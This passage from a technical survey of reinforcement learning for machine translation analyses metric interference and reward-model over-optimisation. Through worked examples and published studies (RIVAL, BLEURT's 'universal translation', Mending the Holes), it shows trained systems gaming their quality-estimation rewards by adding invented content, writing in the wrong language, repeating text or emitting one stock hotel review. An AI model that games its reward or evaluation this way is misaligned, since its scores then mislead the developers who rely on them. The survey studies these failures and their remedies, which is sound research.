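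$$r = r_{\text{translation}} + 20\, r_{\text{reasoning}}.$$

The reward is zero if the output has the wrong format. Detailed reasoning is worth up to 40 points, as much as the difference between a "good" translation (50) and an "excellent" one (90) on the judge's scale. A learner could therefore raise its reward considerably by writing longer reasoning about an average translation.

### Metric interference

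The obvious tools for evaluating these systems are the metrics used to train them, or closely related ones. Pombal, Guerreiro and colleagues (2025), in *Adding Chocolate to MINT*, use the term *metric interference* for the problem that occurs when a metric, or one related to it, has already influenced the translations it is used to evaluate.

A simple model shows why the scores become inflated. Suppose a metric's score is the true quality $q$ plus an error $e$, and that both have a standard deviation of 1 among the candidates for a sentence. The highest score among 20 candidates is on average 1.87 standard deviations above the mean, or

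$$1.87 \times \sqrt{1^2 + 1^2} = 2.64 \text{ points.}$$

Quality and error contribute equally to the variation in scores, so on average only half of this, 1.32 points, is better quality. The other half is error in the candidate's favour. A second metric with errors of the same size, and a correlation of 0.5 with the first metric's errors, would show an average gain of 1.32 + 0.5 × 1.32 = 1.98 points, which is still 50% too high. Only a metric whose errors were unrelated to the first's would show the true gain on average. Metrics with similar network designs that were trained on the same WMT ratings are likely to share errors.

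Pombal and colleagues observed this pattern with the translation model Tower-v2. For each English sentence, they generated 20 Chinese candidates and chose one with MBR decoding.

| Metric used to choose | BLEU | COMET-22 | BLEURT | CometKiwi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (most probable words) | 44.46 | 87.22 | 72.89 | 81.23 |
| COMET-22 | 40.21 | 88.38 | 72.55 | 81.95 |
| BLEURT | 39.14 | 87.06 | 74.33 | 81.65 |

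Each metric improved most when it was used to choose the translations. In ordinary comparisons, when one system leads by more than one COMET point, people prefer it more than 90% of the time, but Pombal and colleagues consider that figure too high for translations selected by COMET. BLEU fell in both cases, while CometKiwi rose. In the other three translation directions they tested, scores on all the learned metrics improved with MBR decoding, so agreement among learned metrics is poor evidence of a real improvement.

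Language models acting as judges have the same problem. When the researchers used the judge Prometheus 2 to select Chinese–English translations, its own average rating rose from 3.54 to 4.06, while COMET fell from 81.6 to 80.8. One reported score for DeepTrans comes from GPT-4o, using the same prompt that DeepSeek-v3 had used to compute the reward. GPT-4o is a different model, but it applies the criteria that DeepTrans had learned to satisfy.

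Interference can also come from training data. Pombal and colleagues trained small models on sets of 80,000 sentence pairs, each selected by a different metric from a pool of 10 million. Nearly all the metrics scored these models above one trained on a random selection, but the top-ranked selection varied by metric, and each metric tended to favour its own. Kocmi and colleagues supplied CometKiwi scores with most of the recommended training corpora for WMT 2025. A team that used these scores to filter its data would have introduced some interference even without reinforcement learning.

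The study did not test reinforcement learning. Pombal and colleagues expect interference to be stronger when a metric chooses the final output than when it is used in training. This is consistent with the comparison of BLEU and COMET, where reranking produced larger shifts than training did. Their expectation does not address how far a policy can drift if training continues for longer.

### How far metrics and people disagree

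In the WMT 2024 competition, automatic metrics ranked Tower-v2 with COMET-based MBR decoding first in all eleven language pairs, but human raters did not. Pombal and colleagues used the human ratings to check whether switching to another metric would have solved the problem. For this system and three other strong ones, they measured how well each metric's comparisons between systems, and the confidence level of those comparisons, matched the human ratings. On a scale from 0 to 1, COMET scored 0.678, even though Tower-v2 had used it to choose translations. MetricX scored 0.652, XCOMET and CometKiwi 0.648, and chrF 0.456.

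They then tried to correct COMET with MintAdjust, which learns to predict a translation's COMET score from several other metrics, using translations chosen without COMET. The predicted score then replaces COMET's own score for every translation in the comparison. This raised agreement slightly, to 0.685, but the other metrics may share some of COMET's errors.

The organisers of WMT 2025 expected a similar bias. Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues (2025), in *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems*, warned that their automatic ranking might favour systems that rerank with quality metrics, and that the human ranking would replace it. Shy-hunyuan-MT led the automatic ranking in all but one language pair. In the final results, Kocmi and colleagues report that people rated it considerably below the best systems. It was still the best of the systems restricted to permitted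 training data, so the metrics had overrated a good system. Human raters preferred Gemini 2.5 Pro, which beat the other models in 14 language pairs. The rankings alone don't show which use of metrics, if any, caused the gap between the automatic and human results.

TranslateGemma's developers published both automatic and human evaluations. MetricX scores improved in all 55 language pairs they tested. They then had professional translators mark errors in ten language pairs, using new texts from WMT 2025. Lower scores are better in both MetricX and MQM. Model sizes are in billions of parameters.

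| | Gemma 3 27B | TranslateGemma 12B | TranslateGemma 27B |
|---|---|---|---|
| MetricX, average of 55 pairs | 4.04 | 3.60 | 3.09 |
| Human MQM, average of ten pairs | 6.43 | 7.94 | 5.85 |
| Human MQM, English–Italian | 2.5 | 2.0 | 1.8 |
| Human MQM, English–German | 2.2 | 3.2 | 2.3 |
| Human MQM, English–Marathi | 4.7 | 4.6 | 3.1 |
| Human MQM, English–Serbian | 10.4 | 15.8 | 8.7 |
| Human MQM, Japanese–English | 11.6 | 15.7 | 13.4 |

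Human raters confirmed that the 27B model had improved, but the human error score fell by only 9%, while MetricX fell by 24%. Seven language pairs improved, the two into German stayed about the same, and Japanese–English got worse.

The 12B model scored better than the original Gemma 3 27B on both MetricX and COMET-22, which the *TranslateGemma Technical Report* presents as a key finding. In the human evaluation, however, it did worse than Gemma 3 27B in seven of the ten language pairs, better in two and equally well in one. The different texts and languages may explain part of the disagreement. But MetricX was also used to help choose the training sources, select the references and supply the reward, so one would expect the model's MetricX score to be inflated. COMET-22 played no direct role in training, and the report treats its scores as evidence that the gains carry over to other metrics.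 The simple model above suggests that COMET-22 can't establish this if its errors are related to those of MetricX.

### What an independent check requires

A check is independent if its errors are unrelated to those of the reward. Overlap scores such as BLEU and chrF meet this condition better than a second learned metric does, if people wrote the references. But they penalise valid rewording, so they can understate a real gain as easily as learned metrics can overstate one. They are also becoming harder to use as independent checks. WMT announced that any references in its 2026 metrics task would be machine translations that people had corrected or that an automatic process had selected. A score against automatically selected references may depend on the metric that selected them.

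Fresh human ratings of the trained system's own output are the strongest check, but the comparison has to isolate the effect of the reward. TranslateGemma's evaluation compares the finished system with the original Gemma 3, so its gains in human ratings combine the effects of training on translations and of reinforcement learning. Comparing the system just before and after reinforcement learning would separate the two effects. A further run with constant or shuffled rewards would show whether the content of the reward mattered.

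The same people should also rate both systems' translations of the same texts, so that harsh raters and difficult sources affect both equally. Google's team followed this practice. WMT's contrastive evaluation goes further by showing the translations side by side. Evaluators also should not use metrics to choose which translations people rate, because a system that people would like might be dropped for its low automatic score. For 2026, WMT planned to stop dropping systems this way and to have people evaluate all submitted systems except obviously bad outliers.

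Even new human ratings can miss the same errors as the reward. Learned metrics are trained on scores from earlier raters, who overlooked many errors in the WMT data. If the new raters work in the same way, they may overlook omissions that the metric failed to penalise, and the system will seem to have improved. More careful annotators reduce this risk, and scores for each error type can reveal a loss that an average conceals. In TranslateGemma's Japanese–English translations, the decline in quality came entirely from mistranslated names, while other types of error became less common.

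## Estimation error and distribution shift during training

During training, the policy keeps changing in the direction that raises the estimator's scores, so its reward can rise faster than its translation quality. An independent check of the finished system can show this gap.

### How a good test result can mislead

Suppose the starting model translates the thunderstorm headline acceptably 999 times out of 1,000. The other time, it adds a flood warning that isn't in the German. The acceptable translations have a true quality of 0.60, and the estimator scores them correctly. The invented warning lowers the true quality to 0.10, but the estimator gives that translation 0.95, perhaps because the longer sentence reads well.

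This estimator appears very accurate on a test set of the starting model's translations, with a mean squared error of 0.001 × (0.95 − 0.10)² = 0.0007. If such inventions are equally rare for other sentences, a collection of 800 rated translations has a 45% chance of containing none, so the estimator may never learn to rate them low.

Reinforcement learning then makes the invention more common. The 2018 experiment needed 765,000 samples for one pass over its talks. At that scale, about 765 samples would contain an invention (fewer at a low sampling temperature). Each one receives a reward of 0.95, compared with an average of about 0.60, so the update makes it more likely. Because the model uses the same parameters for every sentence, inventions also become more likely in other translations. The policy then samples them more often, which reinforces them further.

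By the time half of the translations contain an invention, the estimator's mean squared error has risen from 0.0007 to 0.36, although the estimator hasn't changed. The policy may also have started producing longer or stranger inventions, unlike anything in the rated data or the original test.

### Error that is unrelated to quality

The flood warning is an error in one direction on one kind of translation. Error that is unrelated to quality does less harm. Suppose the candidates for a sentence have a true quality $q$ with standard deviation $\sigma_q$. The estimator adds an error $e$ with a mean of zero and standard deviation $\sigma_e$, so $\hat r = q + e$. If both are normally distributed and independent, the correlation between estimate and quality is

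$$c = \frac{\sigma_q}{\sqrt{\sigma_q^2 + \sigma_e^2}}.$$

As in the earlier example of metric interference, a high estimate is partly good quality and partly a lucky error. On average, quality accounts for a share equal to its share of the variance:

$$\mathbb{E}[q - \bar q \mid \hat r] = \frac{\sigma_q^2}{\sigma_q^2 + \sigma_e^2}\,(\hat r - \bar r) = c^2\,(\hat r - \bar r),$$

where $\bar q$ and $\bar r$ are the averages. Now pick the candidate with the highest estimate out of $n$. If $a_n$ is the expected maximum of $n$ draws from a standard normal distribution, the winner's estimate lies on average $a_n \sigma_q / c$ above the mean. Its true quality therefore lies above the mean by

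$$c^2 \times \frac{a_n\,\sigma_q}{c} = c\,a_n\,\sigma_q.$$

A perfect estimator would gain $a_n\,\sigma_q$, so the imperfect one gains a fraction $c$ of that. The table shows the gains for a correlation of 0.23, in standard deviations of true quality.

| Candidates | Gain with a perfect estimator | True gain at c = 0.23 | Gain according to the estimator |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.16 | 0.27 | 5.1 |
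| 100 | 2.51 | 0.58 | 10.9 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 0.75 | 14.1 |

Kreutzer and colleagues' regression estimator reached a correlation of about 0.23 in the test against edit distance, but that test only roughly indicates how well the estimator ranks translations of the same sentence.

Only 5% of the improvement measured by this estimator is real, but the true gain is positive and keeps growing with the number of candidates, so this kind of error weakens learning without reversing it. However, the estimator would need two to three million candidates to match the gain a perfect estimator gets from five, and errors are unlikely to stay normally distributed that far from the average.

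### The best policy under a penalty

Reinforcement learning changes the probabilities of all translations instead of picking one winner. Developers often limit the change by subtracting a penalty for leaving the starting model $p_0$. The usual measure of distance is the *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence*, which is zero if the two policies are identical. With a penalty of weight $b$ (unrelated to the reward baseline in earlier formulas), the policy maximises

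$$\sum_y p(y)\,\hat r(y) - b \sum_y p(y) \log\frac{p(y)}{p_0(y)}.$$

At the maximum, shifting a little probability from one translation to another can't raise the total, so $\hat r(y) - b \log\big(p(y)/p_0(y)\big)$ must be the same for every translation. Solving for $p$ gives

$$p^*(y) = \frac{p_0(y)\,e^{\hat r(y)/b}}{\sum_{y'} p_0(y')\,e^{\hat r(y')/b}}.$$

The optimum multiplies each translation's starting probability by a factor that grows exponentially with its score, then rescales the probabilities to sum to one. The translation with the flood warning scores 0.35 higher, which multiplies its odds by $e^{3.5} \approx 33$ when $b = 0.1$. Halving $b$ squares this factor to about 1,100, enough to raise a starting probability of one in a thousand to just over one half.

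| Penalty weight b | Share with flood warning | Average estimated reward | Average true quality | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0.1% | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0 |
| 0.2 | 0.6% | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.005 |
| 0.1 | 3.2% | 0.61 | 0.58 | 0.08 |
| 0.05 | 52% | 0.78 | 0.34 | 2.9 |
| 0.02 | over 99.9% | 0.95 | 0.10 | 6.9 |

A developer who saw only the estimated reward would prefer the weakest penalty. Quality also drops abruptly between $b = 0.1$, where the policy is almost as good as the starting model, and $b = 0.05$, where most of its output is wrong.

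The same formula shows what a penalty does when the error is normal and independent of quality. The factor $e^{\hat r/b}$ splits into $e^{q/b}$ and $e^{e/b}$, so at a given $b$ the gain in quality is the same as without error. The error only makes the policy travel further. For a fixed KL divergence $K$, the gain is

$$c\,\sigma_q\sqrt{2K},$$

which is again $c$ times what a perfect estimator would achieve. With $K = 2$, a perfect estimator gains two standard deviations of quality and the weak one gains 0.46.

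### Errors that turn gains into losses

Systematic overrating, as in the flood warning example, is the simplest way for quality to fall. Errors that average to zero at every level of quality can also do harm. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) describes a case where quality has a standard deviation of 1 and the estimator is exact except for outputs within one point of average quality, where its errors have a standard deviation of 2.

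Selecting all outputs with an estimate at least 1 point above average gives an average quality of 0.74. Raising the threshold to 3 points lowers the average quality to 0.34, because most estimates that high belong to ordinary outputs whose quality was greatly overestimated. This is still better than no selection. Translation estimators could behave the same way, since human ratings vary most for translations of middling quality and an estimator may memorise some of that variation.

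A third possibility is *heavy-tailed* error, meaning that the chance of a very large error shrinks more slowly than any exponential function. An output with an extremely high estimate is then probably an ordinary output with one very large error, whereas with light-tailed error it would probably be a good output that is somewhat overestimated. Kwa and colleagues prove that with heavy-tailed error, the estimated reward can rise without limit while the KL divergence approaches zero and quality stays no better than the starting model's.

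Suppose a useless translation has a starting probability of one in a million, but its estimated reward is 1,000 points above average. If the model produces it 1% of the time, the average estimated reward rises by 10 points. The KL divergence from the starting model is only 0.08, so a KL penalty would hardly discourage this.

The reward models that Kwa and colleagues examined seemed to have light tails. Starling 7B-alpha's scores for 16,000 texts from a language model were close to normally distributed. A search for high-scoring token strings found only strings with moderate scores, which the language model would almost never produce. Producing the best of them 1% of the time would have raised the average reward by less than 0.03, at a KL divergence of 13.35.

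Limiting the range of scores prevents the extreme case. But the policy in the flood warning example still collapses under a weak penalty, even though the scores never exceed 1. Kwa and colleagues suggest that dependence between error and quality, rather than heavy tails, explains most of the over-optimisation that other researchers have observed.

Distribution shift can cause such dependence even if the estimator has learned from unlimited ratings. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that an estimator that can't represent human judgment exactly learns the best approximation for the translations it was trained on, while a different approximation would be best for the later policy's translations. Suppose an estimator can only learn a straight-line relation between length and quality. If the starting model's short translations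 tend to omit content, the best line gives longer translations higher scores. Once the policy stops omitting content, longer translations contain padding, but the estimator still rewards them. More ratings of the starting model's output would only help estimate the slope of the same line more precisely.

### Over-optimisation curves

Language-model researchers have measured the rise and fall of true quality more systematically than translation researchers. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced human raters with a large reward model and treated its scores as the true reward. They used preference labels from this model to train smaller reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, then optimised a policy against each. The true reward rose and then fell, while the estimated reward kept rising.

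They described the true reward as a function of $d = \sqrt{K}$, the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model. For best-of-$n$ selection and reinforcement learning respectively, the curves that fitted were

$$R(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d) \qquad \text{and} \qquad R(d) = d(\alpha - \beta \log d).$$

The coefficient $\alpha$ sets the initial gain, and $\beta$ sets the later decline. For reinforcement learning, the true reward peaks at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$. The researchers chose the formula for best-of-$n$ using data for up to 1,000 candidates, and it then accurately predicted the results for up to 60,000.

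The selection effect derived above produces no peak, as Gao and colleagues point out. They attribute the lower initial gain mainly to that effect and the decline mainly to distribution shift. Larger reward models had a smaller $\beta$, and more training data also helped. But with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of all sizes were barely better than chance. This threshold may not apply to translation, but it is a reason to ask how much an estimator can learn from 800 rated translations alone.

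Training a policy directly on preferences, without a separate reward model, doesn't avoid the problem. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement-learning formula also described how these policies' win rates changed with their distance from the starting model.

Gao and colleagues found no clear formula for the effect of the amount of rating data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. If quality is normally distributed, the gain from $M$ comparisons at a KL divergence of $K$ can't exceed

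$$\sigma_q\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1 + 2\,s M)\}},$$

where $s$ is the fraction of all responses that are possible answers to a given prompt. The first limit is the gain of a perfect estimator from the previous calculation. The second arises because $M$ comparisons contain information about at most $2M$ responses, and the best of so many normal draws rises only with the square root of the logarithm.

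Aouad and colleagues tested this using 600 to 300,000 comparisons, again with a large reward model in place of raters. For their smallest estimator, the square root of $\log M$ explained 99.2% of the variation in peak true gain, compared with 80.3% for the square root of $M$. The logarithm itself explained 99.0%, so the exact form of the growth is less certain than the fact that it is slow.

If the gain were exactly proportional to $\sqrt{\log M}$, 500 times as many comparisons would raise it by about 40%. The result also suggests that each doubling of the data justifies optimising further by only about 0.7 in KL divergence. Aouad and colleagues selected or reweighted existing responses and did not train a policy, so the figures may differ in reinforcement learning. They also left tests with human preferences to future work.

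A fixed reward doesn't always fail. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026), a study of reasoning tasks with known answers, compared the reward with the true accuracy on 25,600 of the policy's own samples per run. The average reward stayed 0.04 to 0.06 below the true accuracy for all 100 training steps. The runs were short and the answers were simply right or wrong, but the study shows that developers can measure the gap between reward and truth directly when they know the correct answers.

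### A subtitle estimator with 99.5% accuracy

In translation, too, an estimator passed its test and failed in training. In *RIVAL*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2025) tried to improve the Chinese-to-English translation of video subtitles at the video company Bilibili. They transcribed the speech automatically, removed background music and meaningless utterances, and grouped the sentences in tens to preserve context. The transcripts were full of slang, wordplay and unfinished remarks.

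The researchers had no human translations or ratings. They used GPT-4o to produce "strong" translations and Qwen2.5-7B-Chat, the model they wanted to improve, to produce "weak" ones. After removing pairs that were too similar, they trained a 72-billion-parameter estimator with the Bradley-Terry loss to score the strong translation in each pair above the weak one. They used 60,000 examples to train the estimator and another 60,000 for reinforcement learning.

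The estimator picked the strong translation 99.5% of the time. During reinforcement learning, the policy produced 16 translations of each input, and each translation's reward was its score relative to the group average. The estimated reward rose steadily, but the resulting system was worse than one trained only on GPT-4o's translations. The policy had begun to add content that wasn't in the Chinese, and the estimator gave these translations high scores.

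By GPT-4o's own judgments, the gap between its translations and the policy's narrowed at first, then widened again while the estimator still indicated progress. Li and colleagues attribute this to distribution shift, because the weak translations used to train the estimator came only from the starting model.

The accuracy test was also much easier than the task in reinforcement learning, where the estimator had to rank 16 translations by the same model. Recognising whether GPT-4o or Qwen wrote a translation may require little more than a sense of their styles, and the researchers had already removed the closest pairs. The estimator's 99.5% accuracy on this test therefore doesn't guarantee that it could rank translations well during training.

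To keep the estimator up to date, Li and colleagues retrained it after each round of reinforcement learning. The policy's latest translations became the new weak examples, alongside some from earlier rounds. This makes training a contest with the objective

$$\min_{\hat r}\ \max_{p}\ \ \mathbb{E}_{y \sim p}\big[\hat r(x,y)\big] - \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \text{strong}}\big[\hat r(x,y)\big].$$

The estimator learns to widen the score gap between the strong translations and the policy's, while the policy learns to close it. If translations with invented content earned high scores in one round, they would appear among the weak examples in the next, and retraining would lower their scores.

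The next table gives the subtitle results. GPT-4o scored accuracy and three other qualities from 1 to 4. Round 0 used the estimator trained on the starting model's output.

| System | Accuracy | Average of four scores | CometKiwi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 2.52 | 3.13 | 64.03 |
| Trained on GPT-4o's translations | 2.97 | 3.46 | 65.89 |
| Round 0 | 2.69 | 3.26 | 65.22 |
| Round 1, estimator retrained | 3.28 | 3.68 | 66.27 |
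| Round 2, estimator retrained again | 3.06 | 3.53 | 66.49 |
| GPT-4o | 3.99 | 4.00 | 66.82 |

After one retraining, the system outperformed one trained in the ordinary way on GPT-4o's translations. A second retraining lowered its scores from GPT-4o, although its CometKiwi score rose slightly. Li and colleagues suspect that a preference for strong translations lets the policy change in too many ways. For WMT news data, they therefore gave the estimator a second output that predicts BLEU and used both outputs as rewards.

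| System | English–Chinese BLEU | English–Chinese CometKiwi | Chinese–English BLEU | Chinese–English CometKiwi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 31.50 | 65.41 | 25.60 | 68.61 |
| Trained on strong translations | 38.77 | 71.39 | 32.22 | 71.88 |
| Preference only, round 0 | 33.34 | 69.64 | 28.32 | 69.91 |
| Preference only, round 2 | 30.14 | 71.91 | 26.73 | 73.28 |
| Preference and BLEU, round 0 | 34.76 | 69.12 | 29.52 | 70.16 |
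| Preference and BLEU, round 2 | 39.39 | 72.60 | 33.42 | 73.61 |

In the RIVAL experiment, BLEU fell from round to round with preferences alone, while CometKiwi rose. Adding an output that predicted BLEU stopped this divergence. *Translation with Thought* (Ye, Fu and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar pattern with COMET or CometKiwi as the only reward. BLEU fell quickly until it was added to the reward. In both cases, the later rise in BLEU is weak evidence of better translation because the systems were trained to increase it. In RIVAL, however, CometKiwi also ended slightly higher with the BLEU output than without it.

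The subtitle evaluation depends heavily on GPT-4o, which supplied the strong translations and served as the judge, with its own translations as references. It unsurprisingly gave itself a near-perfect score, and it may score a system that imitates its style too highly. Three volunteers also rated some translations, and Li and colleagues report that the volunteers' averages were close to GPT-4o's. The published table also shows signs of a mistake. Three of the four component scores for round 0 are identical to those of the starting model, and the averages don't quite match their components.

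The experiment doesn't isolate the benefit of retraining either. Later rounds had both more reinforcement learning and a newer estimator, and the published results include no run that trained for as long with the old estimator. The widening gap in the first experiment makes it unlikely that longer training alone would have helped. Li and colleagues also set the weight of the KL penalty in their equations to zero. The fixed estimator therefore failed without the most common safeguard, which might have prevented some of the damage.

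Finally, retraining always treats the strong translation as the better one. This is reasonable while the policy is weak, but as the policy improves, some of its translations will be better than the strong ones they are compared with, and the estimator will learn to penalise these better translations. The method can teach a system to resemble a better translator, but learning where that translator is wrong requires new quality judgments.

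### Staying close, stopping early or rating again

The easiest remedy is a penalty for moving away from the starting model, because it requires no new data. *Rewrite to Translate, Translate to Reward* (2026), which trains a model to rewrite source sentences so that they are easier to translate, uses such a penalty to discourage nonsense that exploits weaknesses in the metric. However, the penalty applies to good departures as well as bad ones. If an excellent translation had the same starting probability (0.001) and score (0.95) as the flood warning, the optimum at $b = 0.05$ would give each a probability of 34%. A penalty strong enough to exclude the flood warning would also exclude the excellent translation. This matters most in a new domain, where the right words often start with low probabilities.

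Stopping early has a similar effect. In experiments by Gao and colleagues, the true reward depended only on how far the policy had moved, whether or not training included a KL penalty. The penalty acted like early stopping, although they warn that this finding may depend on the training settings.

To know when to stop training, developers need a measure of quality other than the reward. In eBay's experiment with star ratings, estimated reward rose while edit distance got worse, so developers relying on the reward alone would have kept training. The controlled study of 2018 used reference translations to decide when to stop. Without references, people could compare an earlier and a later version of the system at regular intervals. Detecting a decline of 2 points on a 100-point scale takes about 400 passages, or 800 ratings, per check if ratings vary as much as we assumed earlier when comparing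 sentence-level and token-level rewards.

Monitoring the rewards takes less effort. The survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) recommends tracking how the distribution of scores changes and examining outputs with unusually high rewards but little independent support. In the flood warning example, if a growing cluster of translations scored 0.95, people would know to read those first.

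New ratings of the policy's current output can correct the estimator's mistakes, which a penalty and early stopping leave in place. Training also makes the relevant mistakes easier to find. There was a 45% chance that the original 800 rated translations would include no example of the invented flood warning. Once the warning appears in 3.2% of translations, that chance is only 4% for a new sample of 100. Kreutzer and colleagues contrasted their stored ratings with earlier work outside translation in which people gave feedback during training.

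Gao and colleagues used their formula to predict the benefit of such updates. If training covers a total distance $d$ in $k$ equal rounds, with a new reward model for each, the final true reward is

$$k \times \frac{d}{k}\Big(\alpha - \beta \log\frac{d}{k}\Big) = d(\alpha - \beta \log d) + \beta\,d \log k.$$

The last term is the gain from updating. The formula also implies that $k$ rounds can reach a peak $k$ times as high, which can't hold indefinitely. The formula assumes that each new reward model is as good for the current policy as the first was for the starting model. The second retraining on subtitles, which lowered GPT-4o's scores, suggests that this assumption can fail quickly.

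New data works best when combined with old data. *Mutual-Taught for Co-adapting Policy and Reward Models* (2025) alternates between updating a language model and its reward model. When the reward model trained only on preference data from the first round, the policy scored 6.3 and 3.5 points lower on two tests of general ability than with mixed data. When it trained only on newer comparisons, the policy's scores dropped less, but the reward model became slightly less accurate, possibly because it was forgetting what it had learned earlier. Li and colleagues kept some earlier translations in their training data for the same reason.

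Some methods update the reward model without new human ratings. *The Flip Side of RLHF* (2026) describes one that uses the reward model's scores to divide the policy's current outputs into good and bad examples, leaves out the ambiguous ones, and trains the reward model on the rest. This keeps the reward model's training data current at little cost. But if the reward model confidently overrates a translation that contains an invented flood warning, that translation will be among the good examples.

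Even updating the estimator with human ratings wouldn't remove the loss from independent error. In Gao and colleagues' formula, these updates reduce only the decline associated with $\beta$ and leave $\alpha$ unchanged. An estimator that keeps a correlation of 0.23 with quality throughout training would still achieve less than a quarter of the gain that a perfect one would at the same distance from the starting model.

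## Errors in the estimator that trained translation systems exploit

Real systems have learned errors from their rewards that are as bad as the one in the made-up flood warning. They have written in the wrong language, added content that wasn't in the source, and produced the same hotel review for hundreds of unrelated sentences. Researchers have fixed most of these failures by changing the reward, usually after seeing what went wrong.

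### A reward that rose while quality fell

In *Improving Machine Translation with Human Feedback*, He, Wang and colleagues (2024) used QE scores to train translation systems without references. The system sampled eight translations of each source sentence and trained on the highest-scoring one as if it were a reference, then repeated the process with new sentences. The researchers tested the general language model LLaMA-2-7B and the multilingual translation system NLLB-200-1.3B, each on language pairs with more and with less training data. When the reward was a version of COMET-QE, BLEURT scores fell during training in three of the four settings while the reward rose.

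One Chinese heading shows what the estimator overrated. The task was to translate it into English.

| Output | COMET-QE score |
|---|---|
| "The rule of drinking Red Label Whisky:" | 2.84 |
| The same heading, followed by five invented rules | 5.60 |
| "So trinkt man Red-Label-Whisky:" (German) | 4.58 |

COMET-QE can give a good German translation a high score even when German is not the target language, because its input includes the source and the translation but doesn't specify the target language. This explains the German output. The five added rules are fluent and on topic, and the ratings used to train COMET-QE probably included few such additions.

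Picking the best of eight samples spreads these errors quickly. If 2% of samples contain an error that always scores highest, about 15% of the selected translations will contain it. If the system then makes the error 15% of the time, about 73% of the next selected translations will contain it. This fits He and colleagues' observation that translations of the wrong length or in the wrong language were uncommon in the early and middle stages of training, then surged.

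### Rules for length and language

Their remedy is a rule that excludes a translation from selection if a language detector identifies the wrong language, or if the translation's length relative to the source falls outside a range calculated from the parallel training data.

The next table shows the worst failure, which occurred when NLLB trained on English–Ukrainian and Ukrainian–Czech in both directions.

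| System | BLEURT, average | COMET, average | chrF, average | BLEURT, Czech–Ukrainian | COMET, Czech–Ukrainian | chrF, Czech–Ukrainian |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 59.4 | 71.2 | 39.5 | 43.4 | 57.3 | 25.7 |
| QE reward | 41.4 | 73.6 | 20.7 | 30.1 | 73.8 | 10.3 |
| QE reward with rules | 65.9 | 79.3 | 49.8 | 55.1 | 72.0 | 43.3 |

Without the rules, BLEURT fell by 18 points and chrF by almost half. When He and colleagues inspected the output, they found that much of it was in the wrong language. The rules turned the loss into a gain of 6.5 points. COMET did not detect the failure, and for Czech–Ukrainian it scored the failed system higher than the repaired one, even though it uses reference translations. The researchers suspect that COMET shares this weakness with COMET-QE because the two metrics are similar.

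The rules made little difference where training had not collapsed. When LLaMA-2 trained on the same language pairs, BLEURT rose from 58.6 to 69.6 without them and to 69.5 with them. The rules also did not help NLLB on the pairs with more data when a different QE model, UniTE, supplied the reward. BLEURT fell from 61.2 to 61.0 without them and to 60.5 with them. He and colleagues suspect that NLLB was exploiting errors in UniTE unrelated to length or language.

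Professional translators compared the LLaMA-2 system trained with the rules to its starting model. They judged the trained system's translations better or equally good in 92.5% of cases for English–Chinese and 87.3% for Chinese–English. Training therefore rarely made a translation worse, but a system that had learned nothing could also score highly because ties count as successes. The translators didn't rate a system trained without the rules or any of the language pairs on which NLLB had collapsed, so the evidence that the rules prevent the collapse comes from automatic scores.

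### One hotel review for a third of the test set

References don't necessarily prevent such failures. In *BLEURT Has Universal Translations*, Yan, Wang and colleagues (2023) trained systems on several metrics that compare a translation with a reference. They used minimum risk training, which is closely related to the policy gradient. The system generates 12 candidates for each sentence, and training raises their probability-weighted average score.

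With BLEURT as the reward, an English–German system increased its BLEURT score by 15% while its BLEU score fell to zero. It produced the same German text, praising a hotel's location and staff, for 689 of the 3,003 test sentences, and that text with one extra capital letter for another 386. These two outputs accounted for 36% of its translations.

The hotel text is poor German that repeats itself and contains the non-word "hilfehilfsbereit", roughly "help-helpful". Yet BLEURT gave it 0.87 when the reference was "123", 0.90 for "a", and 0.83 for "May the sunshine always be with you." BLEURT doesn't take the source text as input, so the reference is its only information about what the translation should mean, but its score for this text hardly depended on the reference.

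Yan and colleagues found many hotel reviews in the translation training data, which would make such sentences easy for the system to produce. They suggest that BLEURT doesn't penalize them because its own training data came partly from similar collections, but they didn't test this by training BLEURT on other data. The failure also depended on the language, with BLEU falling by 97% for English–Chinese and by about half for English–Finnish, but by at most about 7% in the three directions into English.

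BARTScore scores a text by the probability a language model assigns to it. A German–English system trained on this metric translated 278 test sentences as nothing but "Mallorca!" repeated many times. The researchers attribute this to the metric's use of probability, because simple repetition is easy to predict.

Two remedies stopped the collapse in tests on the English–German system. The first combined the BLEURT reward with ordinary training on references, which kept the other metrics from falling when the two parts had roughly equal weight. The second combined BLEURT with another metric, either COMET or BERTScore, which matches the meanings of individual words. With either metric, the trained system produced as many different translations as there were different references. No people rated the results of either remedy.

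### Paraphrases, repetitions and the wrong language

QE rewards are most useful for languages with few references, where their errors are also harder to notice. In *Mending the Holes*, Liu, Ouyang and colleagues (2026) tried to improve translation in 1,016 directions using only untranslated text. Their reward came from MetricX-24, which can score a translation with or without a reference, on a scale from −25 (worst) to 0 (best).

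Training used *group relative policy optimisation* (GRPO) with a weak KL penalty. In GRPO, the policy samples several translations of a sentence, here eight. Each translation's weight in the update is its reward minus the group's average reward, divided by the standard deviation of the group's rewards.

Their systems learned to exploit the following errors in QE scores:

- **Wrong language.** A Japanese translation of an English sentence about the doorbell company Ring scored −3.59, although the task was to translate into Chinese.
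- **Paraphrase of the source.** An English paraphrase of the same sentence scored −0.66. It preserved the meaning, but it wasn't a translation at all.
- **Additions.** A Chinese translation scored −3.70 although it claimed that the company's main business had been attracting customers with doorbells. The source said only that the founder couldn't hear his doorbell from the garage.
- **Repetition.** A system wrote its translation twice. MetricX receives the source, the translation and any reference as one text, so the second copy could pass for a reference that matched the translation perfectly.
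- **Omissions.** Some outputs left out essential information.

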